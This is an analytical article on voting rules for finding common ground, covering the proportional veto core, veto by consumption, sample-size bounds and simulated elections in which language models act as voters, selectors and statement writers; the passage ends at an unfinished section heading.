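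Maximising total welfare takes everybody's preferences into account and lets a strong objection outweigh several mild ones. But a large enough gain for the sixty can still make up for any loss to the forty. Protecting minorities can also reduce total welfare. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-Approval Veto*, study a family of veto rules in a model where voters and candidates are points in space and each voter prefers closer candidates. A higher *k* protects minorities more. At *k* = 1, the total distance between the voters and the winner is at most three times that of the best candidate, but at *k* = 4 it can be up to nine times as large. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Chooi and colleagues suggest combining the two aims by choosing the statement in the core with the highest Borda score.

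A third standard, maximising the welfare of the worst-off person, protects individuals more strongly than the core does. If the insult in the earlier example had a single target among the hundred voters, she couldn't block it on her own under the core, because she would need to prefer more than 99% of the weight and has exactly 99%. The worst-off standard would reject the insult. But it also gives one person as much influence as forty. A statement that 99 people find excellent and one finds intolerable would lose to a statement that all hundred find mediocre.

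Bridging-based ranking is the most widely used approach in practice. Polis and Remesh, two online platforms where people rate one another's statements, sort users into clusters and favour statements with high approval in every cluster. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, uses a bridging algorithm to select the notes it displays. Chooi and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found these notes reduce engagement with false information and slow its spread, so bridging has more evidence from real use than the core does.

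They criticize it for protecting only groups that the system has identified beforehand. Suppose a platform divides a hundred users into a left-wing cluster of sixty and a right-wing cluster of forty, and 80% of each cluster approves of a statement on housing. The statement scores well, even though all twenty users who object may be tenants, spread across the two clusters. Under the core, the twenty can block the statement if they all prefer the same set of statements to it and that set has more than 80% of the weight. Nobody has to know in advance that tenants are a relevant group.

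That condition is demanding, because the tenants must agree on which statements are better as well as on which one is bad. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, show why it is hard to drop. Suppose two voters rank three options in opposite orders, and each blocks the option she ranks last. If they could also block an option together without agreeing on what is better, they would remove the middle one, which both rank second to last, and nothing would be left. The core's guarantee therefore gives little protection to people who dislike the same statement for different reasons, whereas a bridging score would at least reflect their disapproval.

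### Does the absence of a veto amount to agreement?

Every voter in the earlier example ranks C second. The core treats that ranking the same way whether a voter likes C nearly as much as their favourite or barely tolerates it. Moulin's core also always contains at least one statement, so finding one there is no evidence that the group agrees on anything. Palomo Hernández's objection that the Habermas Machine makes agreement inevitable therefore applies equally to any system that simply reports a statement from the core.

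In extreme cases, the core contains only a statement that nobody approves of. Halpern and colleagues give an example with three voters and four options. Each voter approves of a different pair from *b*, *c* and *d*, so each of those options has two approvals, while *a* has none. Each voter ranks the two options she approves of first, then *a*, and the remaining option last. Any single voter can veto the option she ranks last, so the three voters remove *b*, *c* and *d*, leaving only *a* in the core.

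*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any number of voters. With a hundred voters and 101 equally weighted statements, a hundred of the statements can have 99 approvals each while the core contains only the one with none. Critical epsilon makes this less alarming, because each of the popular statements has a value of only about 0.0001, so even a tiny tolerance would put them back in the core. But the statement nobody approves still scores slightly better than those with 99 approvals. Very small differences in critical epsilon are therefore weak evidence of which statement has more support.

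Dong and colleagues looked for the problem in real and constructed data, using a version of the core in which voters can't help block an option they approve of. One dataset contained 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-generated answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 52 of them, the core included an answer that fewer than half approved of. The same happened in all nine election surveys, where the least popular candidate in the core typically had about 4% approval. These figures may overstate the problem for a system that needs only one statement, because it could choose a more popular member of the core. This version of the core also includes more options than Moulin's does.

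Requiring majority approval instead doesn't solve the problem, because in 50 of the 319 cases an answer passed that test even though a minority was entitled to block it. Dong and colleagues conclude that sufficient support and minority protection are separate requirements, and they add a third, that no clearly better option is available.

They also propose an approval-weighted veto core, which combines the first two. A coalition's power depends on how many people approve of the statement it is challenging. If 10 people out of 100 oppose a statement and all the others approve of it, those 10 can veto about 11% of the options, close to their proportional share, while 40 opponents could veto about 67%. A statement needs approval from at least half of the voters to survive, so the core can be empty.

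With equal weights, this version can distinguish a second choice that the sixty and the forty approve of from one they only prefer to their last choice. If the sixty approve of A and C, and the forty approve of B and C, it selects C. If the sixty approve only of A and the forty only of B, it selects nothing, which describes that group more accurately than C would.

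## How many statements and voters must be sampled to find common ground?

Whether a statement belongs to the proportional veto core depends on every statement the generator could write and on what every voter thinks of them. No consultation can collect all of this, so a practical method has to work from samples and use a voting rule that reliably picks a core statement.

### Picking a core statement from complete ballots

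In voting by veto, voters take turns striking out the option they like least. Moulin extended this to any number of voters and statements by copying the statements and giving each voter several strikes. With the hundred voters and three statements of the earlier example, there could be 167 copies of each statement and five strikes per voter, for a total of 501 copies and 500 strikes. The sixty voters who rank B last use 167 of their 300 strikes on B and the other 133 on C. The other forty use 167 of their 200 strikes on A and 33 on C. This leaves one copy of C, so C wins.

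The order of the turns doesn't matter here because C is the only core statement. When the core has several statements, the order can decide which of them wins. According to *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023), every core statement wins under some order, and no statement outside the core wins under any order.

Ianovski and Kondratev removed the need for an order by having all voters act at once. In their rule, veto by consumption, each voter "eats" their least-liked remaining statement, all at the same speed, and moves on to their next least-liked when it is gone. The last statement to disappear wins. Suppose each statement has 120 units and each voter eats one unit a minute.

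| Time | What the voters have just eaten | A left | B left | C left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 minutes | The sixty ate B, the forty ate A | 40 | 0 | 120 |
| 3 minutes | The sixty ate C, the forty ate A | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 3.6 minutes | Everyone ate C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The voters finish B first, then A, so C wins. A could not have won, because the forty eat only A while any of it remains. They eat 40% of the total, and A is only a third of it, so they would finish A before the end. The general proof works the same way. While a statement remains, a coalition that can block it eats only that statement and ones the coalition likes less. It finishes them all before the end, so the blocked statement cannot win.

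When Ianovski and Kondratev randomly generated 100 voters' rankings of ten statements, the core contained 58% of the statements on average, but veto by consumption almost always produced a single winner.

*Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) extends the rule to statements with unequal weights by giving them different sizes. If A has half of the total weight and B and C have a quarter each, the sixty finish B and then C while the forty are still eating A. A therefore wins, and it is the only core statement under these weights. For practical use, the paper proposes setting each statement's size to the number of voters who rank it first. C then has size zero, so it disappears as soon as a voter reaches it, and A wins again.

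### Measuring how far a statement is from the core

Veto by consumption finds a core statement but doesn't give the critical epsilon of the others. Working that out directly from the definition would mean checking every coalition, and a hundred voters can form about 10³⁰ of them. Chooi and colleagues avoid this by extending a test that Ianovski and Kondratev devised for core membership. It treats the ballots as a network of water pipes. To test statement A against a list of *m* equally weighted statements and *n* voters, the network has three kinds of pipe:

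- one of capacity *m* from the source to each voter
- one of unlimited capacity from each voter to every statement she likes less than A
- one of capacity *n* from each statement other than A to the drain.

A minimum cut is the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity that must be closed so that no water reaches the drain. After the cut, some voters still receive water and some statements still have an open drain. No pipe can connect these voters to these statements, or water would get through, so all of these voters prefer all of these statements to A. They are the coalition with the strongest case against A, because the minimum cut leaves as much of the network open as possible. The critical epsilon is the coalition's share of the voters plus these statements' share of the list, minus 1.

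In the example, only the sixty voters like anything less than A, so all the water flows through them. Their sixty pipes can carry 60 × 3 = 180 in total, less than the 200 that the drains of B and C can carry, so the pipes are the ones to close. That leaves the forty voters and the statements B and C, and 0.4 + 0.667 − 1 is about 0.067, the same value as before. A computer can do this quickly for a hundred voters and a hundred statements, but the calculation requires every voter's complete ranking.

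### Random voters and random statements

To find common ground without complete rankings, Chooi and colleagues run voting by veto on a sample:

1. Draw τ (tau) statements from the statement distribution.
2. Draw a random voter, ask which remaining statement she likes least, and delete it.
3. Repeat step 2 until one statement is left, which takes τ − 1 draws of a voter.

A very small sample can easily give the wrong result. Suppose the draw produces A, B and C once each, and two voters decide between them. C wins if the voters come from different camps, which happens 48% of the time. A wins if both belong to the sixty (36%), and B wins if both belong to the forty (16%).

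Chooi and colleagues prove that the following sample size is large enough:

τ = (8/ε²) × ln[(32/(ε²δ)) × ln(32/(ε²δ))]

ε is the tolerance and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, τ is about 10,800. With a probability of at least 95%, the surviving statement has a critical epsilon of at most 0.1, measured against the whole population and every statement the generator could write.

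The formula does not include the size of the population. The same is true of opinion polls, where a thousand respondents tell a pollster about as much about a country as about a city. But a poll estimates one number, whereas the core involves every possible coalition, and no sample could represent all of them accurately.

The proof avoids this problem by considering only one coalition for each sampled statement. If a statement's critical epsilon is above the tolerance ε, some coalition can block it, and that coalition's share of the voters plus the weight of the statements it prefers exceeds 1 + ε. Even if the sample understates each of these by up to ε/4, their sum is still above 1. The coalition's members in the sample can then block the statement within the sample, so voting by veto won't choose it.

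The sample therefore has to represent at most 10,800 coalitions well, however many people there are. For each coalition, the chance that the sample understates either number by more than 2.5 percentage points is below three in a million. Over all 10,800 coalitions, these chances add up to about 3%, which is within the permitted 5%.

### Why finding a good statement is harder than generating one

About 30 draws are enough to make it very likely that the sample contains a statement within the tolerance. Chooi and colleagues prove that such statements always have a combined weight of at least ε. In their proof, each voter in turn strikes out her least-liked remaining statements, up to a weight of (1 − ε)/*n*. The statements left at the end have a combined weight of ε, and no coalition can block any of them. With ε = 0.1, each draw has at least a 10% chance of producing one of these statements,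 so the chance that all 30 draws miss is at most 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

Recognising the right statement takes more draws. Suppose half of the voters prefer statement X to statement Y, and the other half prefer Y to X. The generator writes one of them 61% of the time and the other 39%, but nobody knows which is more common. Half of the voters can block a statement only if the generator writes the one they prefer more than 60% of the time. If X is the more common statement, its supporters can therefore block Y, but Y's supporters can't block X. The same holds in reverse if Y is more common, so the only right answer is whichever statement the generator writes more often.

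Seven draws will contain both statements, and so a right answer, more than 95% of the time. But the only way to identify the right answer is to count which statement comes up more often, and it takes about 50 draws for the more common one to be 95% likely to be ahead. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a split of 51.1% to 48.9%, it takes about 5,600. Making the tolerance ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many draws, so the number grows with 1/ε², while the number needed just to contain a good statement grows with 1/ε. A matching example, in which the generator produces both statements equally often and the voters are split slightly unevenly, shows that the number of questions to voters must also grow with 1/ε².

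No algorithm can avoid this growth, but it accounts for only a factor of ten in the gap between 30 and 10,800, since 1/ε² is ten times 1/ε at a tolerance of 0.1. The rest comes from constants and logarithms in the proof, which must hold for every possible electorate. So 10,800 is enough in all cases, but nobody has shown that so many are necessary, and Chooi and colleagues got good results in simulations with samples of only 20.

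In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) arrive at similarly large numbers from a different definition of consensus. They place statements along a line, assume that each voter approves of one stretch of it, and look for the stretch with the highest net approval, giving more weight to positions that come up more often. Their bound also grows with roughly 1/ε². It has an additional factor of *n*², where *n* is the number of voters, but only because they add up agreement over all voters, which makes ε a total too. If the error per voter is fixed instead, *n* cancels out, and larger populations don't need more statements. For an error of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the same 5% chance of failure, their formula gives about 64,000 statements, each of which every voter has to judge. In their first experiments, which simulated 100 voters, choosing the questions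 selectively reduced the number to what they consider practical.

### What this would ask of people

The first voter in the sampling algorithm would have to read 10,800 statements to find the one she likes least. Comparing two statements at a time is easier. She compares the first two, then compares the one she likes less with the third, and so on, for a total of 10,799 questions. Later voters have fewer statements left to compare, but all the voters together still answer about 58 million questions.

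| Tolerance ε (5% chance of failure) | Draws to contain a good statement | Draws to identify one | Pairwise questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 2,400 | 2.9 million |
| 0.1 | 30 | 10,800 | 58 million |
| 0.05 | 60 | 47,900 | 1.1 billion |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the average voter would answer about 5,400 questions, which would take 15 hours at ten seconds per question. Voters would have to take turns, because each needs to know what earlier voters deleted.

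Chooi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method needs at least *nm*/2 pairwise questions to find a core statement for *n* voters and *m* statements, no matter how it orders the questions. That is also about 58 million here. However, this limit applies to finding an exact core statement within the sample. The original task allows a tolerance of ε, and its proven minimum grows only with 1/ε², so a different approach might need far fewer questions.

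Real consultations collect much less. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations that together received 6.88 million votes, less than an eighth of 58 million. The largest, run by the German political movement Aufstehen in 2018, had 33,547 participants and a little over 2 million votes, or about 60 per person. Polis users also vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time, so their votes don't show which of two acceptable statements they prefer.

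Participants typically vote on only some of the comments. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues prove in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that this makes it impractical to fix in advance which comments each person will see. The questions should instead depend on earlier answers, as they do in voting by veto. The paper studies how to choose several representative comments, but the lesson probably also applies to choosing a single statement.

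The participants are not a random sample either. Gelauff points out that the organisers effectively decide who hears about a conversation. The theorem assumes that voters are drawn at random from the population, so if a consultation is open to anyone, the guarantee covers at best the kind of people who take part.

Language models could answer the questions much more cheaply. Chooi and colleagues estimate that ranking 100 statements for 100 simulated voters by pairwise comparison would cost $8.25, which pays for about 66,000 comparisons. At that rate, 58 million comparisons would cost roughly $7,000, but the guarantee would then cover only the model's predictions.

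### Are 16 candidates enough?

The Habermas Machine writes 16 candidate statements for each simulated election, and the members vote on four finalists. In a group of five, a tolerance of 0.2 amounts to ignoring one member of each coalition. The probability that at least one randomly drawn statement falls within that tolerance is at least 97% for sixteen draws and at least 59% for four. Each finalist has won a simulated election, so whether the finalists have better odds than four random draws depends on the rule that chose them.

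The formula for τ gives no guarantee for samples this small. Even at ε = 1, where no coalition can block anything, it requires 67 statements. The formula is too strict for the Habermas Machine, which predicts a ranking for every member and so doesn't need to sample voters. Without voter sampling, the same reasoning as in the proof shows that about 500 statements would be enough for a tolerance of 0.1.

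Even with 500 candidate statements, Schulze's rule can pick one that a minority is entitled to block. Chooi and colleagues suggest replacing it with a rule that always chooses from the core, such as veto by consumption. In the simulated elections, this would require no more information from participants, because veto by consumption can use the rankings the system already predicts.

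## Which voting rules find common ground in simulation?

Veto by consumption always elects a core statement when it has every voter's complete ranking. The theory gives no guarantee for the wider population when the rule uses a sample of only 20 voters and 20 statements. Chooi and colleagues therefore tested the rule in a simulation alongside Borda, Schulze, instant runoff and plurality. Each voter was a language model playing a persona, a written description of an invented person.

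### A hundred invented voters at a time

The researchers started with 13 questions about American politics and had 100 simulated voters rate their agreement with 100 statements on each question, from 0 to 10. They treated a question as more polarising the closer its average rating was to 5, and kept the three most and three least polarising. The most polarising were abortion (6.2), the Electoral College (6.3) and access to healthcare (7.2). The least polarising were policing (8.9), trust in elections (8.4) and the balance between environmental protection and economic growth (8.0). An average near 5 could also mean that everyone is lukewarm, but abortion and the Electoral College also had the widest spread of ratings.

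The personas came from a published set of 1,000, informed by the US census, which describes each person's job, religion, politics and pastimes. Of these, 815 are adults. For each topic, the researchers went through these steps ten times:

1. Draw 100 adult personas.
2. Have gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write one statement of two to four sentences from each persona's point of view.
3. Have the same model rank all 100 statements on behalf of each persona.
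4. Draw 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements at random, and do this four times.
5. Apply every voting rule to each of the four samples, and work out the winner's critical epsilon against all 100 voters and all 100 statements, with equal weights.

This makes 40 elections per topic, although the published percentages for the environment and trust in elections are consistent with 36. For comparison, the researchers also scored statements picked at random from all 100.

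In the third step, when the model had to rank 100 statements at once, it often returned a default order, such as the one in which they were presented. Having it score the statements didn't help. At its low reasoning setting, the resulting rankings were almost exactly the reverse of the presentation order (a correlation of −0.99). The researchers instead had the model pick its ten favourite and ten least favourite statements, set those aside, and repeat with the rest. In a test, this produced 98 different rankings for 100 personas, with almost no correlation with the presentation order (0.04). The rankings still contain some noise, since letting the model reason for longer produced rankings that correlated with these at only 0.80. These checks also don't show whether real people would rank the statements the same way.

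The instructions for the second step ask for a "bridging statement" that reflects the persona's values but aims to find common ground. The lists therefore probably contain few blunt demands, which would help explain why even the statements on abortion had an average rating above 6. Chooi and colleagues tried three other ways of generating statements, for example without personas, or after showing the model what others had written. They kept this version partly because its results were easier to analyse, so the gaps between the rules might differ with other kinds of statements.

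### The results

The table shows the mean critical epsilon of each rule's winners. Lower is better, and 0 means that a statement is in the core.

| Topic | Veto by consumption | Borda | Schulze | Instant runoff | Plurality | Random statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0108 | 0.0203 | 0.0865 | 0.0609 |
| Electoral College | 0.0000 | 0.0023 | 0.0040 | 0.0233 | 0.0460 | 0.0108 |
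| Healthcare | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 | 0.0063 | 0.0158 | 0.0082 |
| Policing | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.0040 | 0.0133 | 0.0268 | 0.0103 |
| Environment | 0.0000 | 0.0014 | 0.0033 | 0.0086 | 0.0142 | 0.0108 |
| Trust in elections | 0.0014 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0128 | 0.0072 |

The five rules rank in the same order on all six topics, but most of the differences are very small. A critical epsilon of 0.01 amounts to ignoring one voter in a hundred. Schulze is worse than veto by consumption by one voter in a hundred on abortion and by less than half a voter in a hundred on the other topics. Chooi and colleagues describe Schulze's values as an order of magnitude higher, which is roughly true, but the ratio is large mainly because veto by consumption's values are so close to zero. Plurality is the only rule with a large average, at almost nine voters in a hundred on abortion and almost five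 on the Electoral College.

The differences are small partly because most statements were already in the core. With 100 voters and 100 equally weighted statements, critical epsilon is always a whole number of hundredths, so any value below 0.01 must be 0. The next table uses this to show how often each rule picked a core statement, and includes the 99th percentile of critical epsilon to show how bad the worst results were.

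| Rule | In the core, abortion | In the core, other topics | 99th percentile, abortion | 99th percentile, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 95% | 92–100% | 0.0161 | 0–0.023 |
| Borda | 87.5% | 83–97.5% | 0.1432 | 0.010–0.037 |
| Schulze | 75% | 77.5–87.5% | 0.1432 | 0.027–0.052 |
| Instant runoff | 65% | 42.5–75% | 0.2327 | 0.027–0.143 |
| Plurality | 45% | 22.5–62.5% | 0.3344 | 0.099–0.209 |
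| Random statement | 58% | 71–74% | 0.3101 | 0.080–0.180 |

A few elections had much worse outcomes than the averages suggest. On abortion, the 99th percentile of the critical epsilon is 0.1432 for both Borda and Schulze. With 40 elections, this percentile depends only on the two worst results, which must have been 0.07 and 0.19 under the usual method of calculating percentiles. A critical epsilon of 0.19 is a serious failure to find common ground. It occurs if, for example, 45 of the 100 voters all prefer the same 74 statements to the chosen one. Without this one election, Borda's average on abortion would fall from 0.0075 to about 0.003. By the same calculation, the worst result for veto by consumption on abortion was 0.02.

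On abortion, Borda usually does almost as well as veto by consumption, but it does far worse in one of the 40 elections. One case is too few to estimate reliably how often this would happen, and the 40 elections are not independent because they come from only ten sets of voters.

### Why plurality does worse than a random pick

Plurality has a higher average than a random pick on all six topics, and instant runoff has a higher average than a random pick on two, the Electoral College and policing. Chooi and colleagues call the plurality result surprising but don't explain it. A likely reason is that when 20 voters choose among 20 statements, a handful of first-place votes is enough to win.

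Suppose six of 20 voters rank a one-sided statement P first, and the other 14 rank it last. Each of the 14 has a different conciliatory statement as her favourite, so P wins by six first places to one. Yet those 14 voters, 70% of the total, prefer all 19 other statements to P. The 19 statements have a combined weight of 0.95, and a coalition of 70% needs 0.3, so P has a critical epsilon of 0.65. A random pick would choose P one time in 20. Something similar may have happened in the simulation. Personas who all try to build bridges will probably write many similar statements and split the vote among them, while supporters of a sharper position all vote for the same statement.

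Instant runoff would avoid choosing P, because as the conciliatory statements are eliminated, their votes go to the ones that remain. But it can eliminate a statement that every voter ranks second, because nobody ranks it first and it has no votes in the first round.

Borda comes closest to veto by consumption, probably because it subtracts a point for every place that a statement drops on any ballot. A minority that ranks a statement low can therefore hurt its chances. For example, 40 out of 100 voters can block a statement only if they all prefer at least 61 of the 100 statements to it. Each then gives it at most 38 points out of 99, so it gets at most about 75% of all possible points, even if the other 60 voters rank it first. Under Schulze's rule, the statement is certain to win if those 60 rank it first.

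Borda protects smaller groups less well. Ten voters can block a statement if they all prefer 91 others to it, but that statement can still get up to 91% of the possible points if everyone else ranks it first. Borda therefore offers no guarantee, but Chooi and colleagues suggest it as a good practical compromise because it is easy to calculate and explain. It is also vulnerable to clones.

### The same rules on real ballots

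To test the pattern outside the simulation, Chooi and colleagues applied the five rules to four datasets from PrefLib, a public library of voting data. The datasets cover elections recorded by the British campaign group Electoral Reform Society, local elections in Poland, rankings from the Habermas Machine trials, and votes from the Eurovision Song Contest. The four standard rules finished in a similar order, with Borda always best and plurality always worst. Because the rules had complete ballots this time, veto by consumption was guaranteed to pick a core option, so the test is informative only about the other four.

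Plurality did much better than a random pick on this data. In the Polish elections, the average critical epsilon was 0.205 for a random candidate and around 0.006 for plurality. The figures were 0.116 and roughly 0.05 for the Electoral Reform Society, 0.163 and roughly 0.016 for the Habermas Machine, and 0.163 and roughly 0.025 for Eurovision. Plurality's poor results in the simulation therefore don't generalize. They probably depend on having a small sample of voters and a long list of mostly acceptable statements. Real elections tend to include candidates whom few people want, which makes a random pick much riskier.

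The Habermas Machine data is the most relevant because it contains real people's rankings of generated statements. Schulze's rule, which the machine uses, did better than plurality, so its average critical epsilon was below about 0.016. When five people rank four statements, the smallest possible critical epsilon above zero is 0.05. If most of the data has that form, at least two thirds of Schulze's winners were in the core. The rule therefore seems to have overridden minorities in these groups less often than the worst case would suggest. However, the check only compares each winner with the other statements on the ballot. A minority may have preferred many statements that the machine could have written but didn't put on the ballot.

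### Does the yardstick favour veto by consumption?

Ianovski and Kondratev designed veto by consumption to pick core statements. The experiment scores each rule by how close its winners are to the core, so the good results of veto by consumption are unsurprising. Schulze would have had the same advantage if the experiment had instead counted how often each rule's winner beats every other statement head to head.

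The main reply is that veto by consumption used only a fifth of the voters and a fifth of the statements. The published percentages imply that its winner was still in the core of the full population in 225 of 232 elections, and it was never more than 0.03 away. This is evidence that small samples can be enough, at least for populations like these. The objection also applies less to the order of the other four rules, since none of them was designed to pick from the core.

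But this reply only shows that veto by consumption meets the standard, and others are possible. *k-Approval Veto* defines a range of veto cores in which a statement's weight depends on how many voters rank it among their top *k*. If *k* equals the number of statements, all weights are equal and the core is Moulin's. If *k* is 1, only first places count. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes the choice of *k* as a trade-off between majority power and minority protection. The experiment used equal weights, the end of the range that protects minorities most. With weights based on first places, P's critical epsilon in the earlier example would fall from 0.65 to 0.4, so plurality would look less bad.

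The rules could also rank differently on a bridging score. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good bridging metric should consider many ways of dividing the participants into groups, whereas Polis and Remesh use one fixed division. Chooi and colleagues report only critical epsilon, so we don't know whether veto by consumption would also come first on a bridging score.

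The results also don't show whether the personas approved of the winners. Dong and colleagues consider doubling every group's veto power so that a majority could block statements it disapproves of, but they look for an alternative because this would also double the power of very small groups. Applying their approval-based standard to the simulation would require knowing which statements each persona finds acceptable. The high average ratings on policing suggest that most winners on that topic would meet the standard, but this is much less certain for abortion, where the average was 6.2 and opinions varied widely.

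## Do language models find common ground as well as voting rules do?

Chooi and colleagues also tested a GPT model in place of a voting rule. In the same simulated elections, the model either picked an existing statement or wrote a new one, and the researchers scored that statement by its critical epsilon. Veto by consumption had a lower average critical epsilon than every version of the model on every topic. How the model compared with the other voting rules depended on the topic and on the information it received. The largest failures came when all the voters were conservative.

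### Six selectors and four synthesisers

Three of the selectors chose from the 20 sampled statements, and the other three chose from all 100. In each set, one selector received only the statements, one also received the 20 voters' rankings, and one also received descriptions of those voters. To keep costs down, the descriptions gave only seven facts per voter: age, sex, race, education, occupation, political views and religion.

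The four synthesisers received different information too:

- only the topic
- the topic and the 20 statements
- the topic, the 20 statements and the 20 voters' rankings of them
- the topic and the descriptions of the 20 voters (the published prompt suggests that this version also received the statements).

The synthesiser with rankings is the fairest match for a voting rule, because it works from the same 20 ballots. The topic-only version gets no information about the voters, so its statements show what the model writes by default. Every synthesiser was prompted to write two to four sentences expressing a "reasonable middle ground that could satisfy diverse perspectives". Those given the existing statements were also told to write something different from them.

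### How a new statement gets a place in old rankings

The simulated voters had already ranked the 100 original statements, so the researchers needed to find out where each voter would put the new one. They tried four methods:

- show the model all 100 statements in the voter's order and ask for the new one's position
- split the ranking into five blocks, ask for a position in each, and add the five answers together
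- compare the new statement with each of the 100 in turn
- have the voter rank everything again, and note where the new statement lands.

The researchers tested each method by removing a statement from a finished ranking, having the method put it back, and comparing its new position with the original. Ten statements and 100 voters gave 1,000 tests per method. They chose to rank all the statements again because this came closest to the original positions at a reasonable cost.

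Chooi and colleagues gave each new statement a weight of zero, to judge every method's result against the same 100 statements. This puts new statements at a slight disadvantage. A single voter out of 100 can block a statement only if the statements she prefers to it have a total weight above 0.99. If she ranks an original statement last, she prefers the other 99, which have a total weight of 0.99, so she can't block it alone. If she ranks a new statement last, she prefers all 100 originals, which have a total weight of 1, so she can block it. A reworded copy of an original statement can therefore score up to 0.01 worse than the original just because it is new, and many of the differences between methods are smaller than that.

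A second baseline in the experiment gives an idea of the effect. The researchers took a random statement written for a persona outside the 100 voters and placed it in the rankings in the same way. On five of the six topics, these statements were in the core 6 to 18 percentage points less often than random original statements. That gap may be partly because each original statement was written for one of the voters, who presumably likes it.

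### Writing a new statement for a mixed population

The table shows the mean critical epsilon over 40 elections per topic for the synthesisers. Lower is better.

| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | Policing | Environment | Trust in elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.0014 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
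| Synthesiser, topic only | 0.0103 | 0.0093 | 0.0080 | 0.0045 | 0.0085 | 0.0200 |
| Synthesiser, statements | 0.0055 | 0.0108 | 0.0090 | 0.0128 | 0.0168 | 0.0238 |
| Synthesiser, statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0053 | 0.0038 | 0.0025 | 0.0080 | 0.0095 |
| Synthesiser, personas | 0.0030 | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0058 | 0.0105 |
| Random new statement | 0.0700 | 0.0100 | 0.0108 | 0.0100 | 0.0073 | 0.0110 |
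| Random original statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 | 0.0103 | 0.0108 | 0.0072 |

Chooi and colleagues write that the synthesisers achieve a smaller critical epsilon than many standard voting rules, including Schulze, instant runoff and plurality. This is true of plurality if the synthesiser has rankings or personas, since both versions beat it on all six topics. It is mostly untrue of Schulze, which the four synthesisers beat in five of 24 comparisons across the six topics and tie in one. Even the version with rankings beats Schulze only on abortion and policing.

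These losses are too small to show that the synthesiser with rankings is worse than Schulze. Its largest deficit is 0.0062, on trust in elections, and a new statement can lose up to 0.01 through the scoring method alone. Its deficit against veto by consumption, at most 0.0081, is also within that margin. For a mixed population, these averages therefore don't show which of the three is best, though the synthesiser clearly did better than Schulze on abortion. Its 40 scores on that topic add up to only 0.12, so no single election can have scored worse than that, whereas Schulze and Borda each had one result of 0.19.

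The synthesiser is much less useful without rankings or personas. When it received only the 20 statements, it did far better than a random original statement on abortion (0.0055 against 0.0609), but it tied on the Electoral College and did worse on the other four topics. Against a random new statement, which is the fairer comparison, it also did better on healthcare, but only by 0.0018. Its advantage is probably limited because a GPT model wrote the original statements from very similar instructions, so another statement of the same kind won't stand out.

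Chooi and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that a language model's idea of common ground matches the proportional veto core. The evidence on abortion supports this, because even the topic-only synthesiser scored 0.0103, compared with 0.0700 for a random new statement. On the other topics, a random statement also scores so low that the comparison shows little.

On five of the six topics, the synthesiser did worse when it read the 20 statements than when it knew only the topic. This may be because it had to write something different from them. If the existing statements already express what most people share, a new one has to move away from it. Adding the rankings reduced the average by 45% to 80%, depending on the topic, so the model got useful information from them.

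### Picking an existing statement

The selectors' scores are easier to interpret because selectors can pick only original statements, so the disadvantage of new statements doesn't affect their scores.

| Selector | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | Policing | Environment | Trust in elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 statements | 0.0038 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 | 0.0108 | 0.0103 | 0.0094 |
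| 20 statements and rankings | 0.0143 | 0.0365 | 0.0163 | 0.0085 | 0.0075 | 0.0056 |
| 20 statements and personas | 0.0125 | 0.0028 | 0.0095 | 0.0195 | 0.0100 | 0.0067 |
| 100 statements | 0.0013 | 0.0050 | 0.0068 | 0.0055 | 0.0014 | 0.0053 |
| 100 statements and rankings | 0.0593 | 0.0425 | 0.0055 | 0.0115 | 0.0114 | 0.0075 |
| 100 statements and personas | 0.0050 | 0.0023 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 | 0.0086 | 0.0039 |

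Schulze has a lower average than the selector in 30 of the 36 comparisons. The best selector overall is probably the one that read all 100 statements and nothing else. On abortion, it came close to veto by consumption (0.0013 against 0.0008), although it had no information about the voters. It had five times as many statements to choose from, but that doesn't explain why it could recognise a good one. Apparently the model can often tell from the text alone which statement on abortion a mixed group will accept.

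More information usually made the selectors worse. Adding rankings raised the average in eight of twelve cases, and adding personas raised it in seven. Chooi and colleagues say that extra information "slightly degrades performance", but some of the effects are large. On abortion, adding the rankings raised the average for the selector with all 100 statements from 0.0013 to 0.0593, which is about as bad as picking at random. The share of its choices in the core fell from 87.5% to 50%. On the Electoral College, that share fell from 70% to 35%.

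One possible cause is the wording of the prompts. The selector that received only the 20 statements was told to look for a reasonable middle ground that could satisfy diverse perspectives, but the selector that also received rankings was not. However, the prompt for 100 statements seems to have kept similar instructions when the rankings were added, and the results there worsened more on both abortion and the Electoral College.

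The model may also have given too much weight to first-place rankings. On the Electoral College, the published 99th percentile for the selector with 20 statements and rankings is 0.2088, the same as for plurality. With 40 elections, that number implies that the two worst results were 0.16 and 0.24 for both methods. The simplest explanation is that the selector picked the plurality winner in those elections. This is indirect evidence from a few cases, and the researchers don't report which statements the model chose.

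If models misread the ballots, that would help explain why rankings hurt the selectors but helped the synthesisers. A selector that misreads the ballots can choose a one-sided statement that several voters ranked first. A synthesiser that misreads them still has to write a middle-ground statement, so it will probably produce something moderate.

### When all the voters lean the same way

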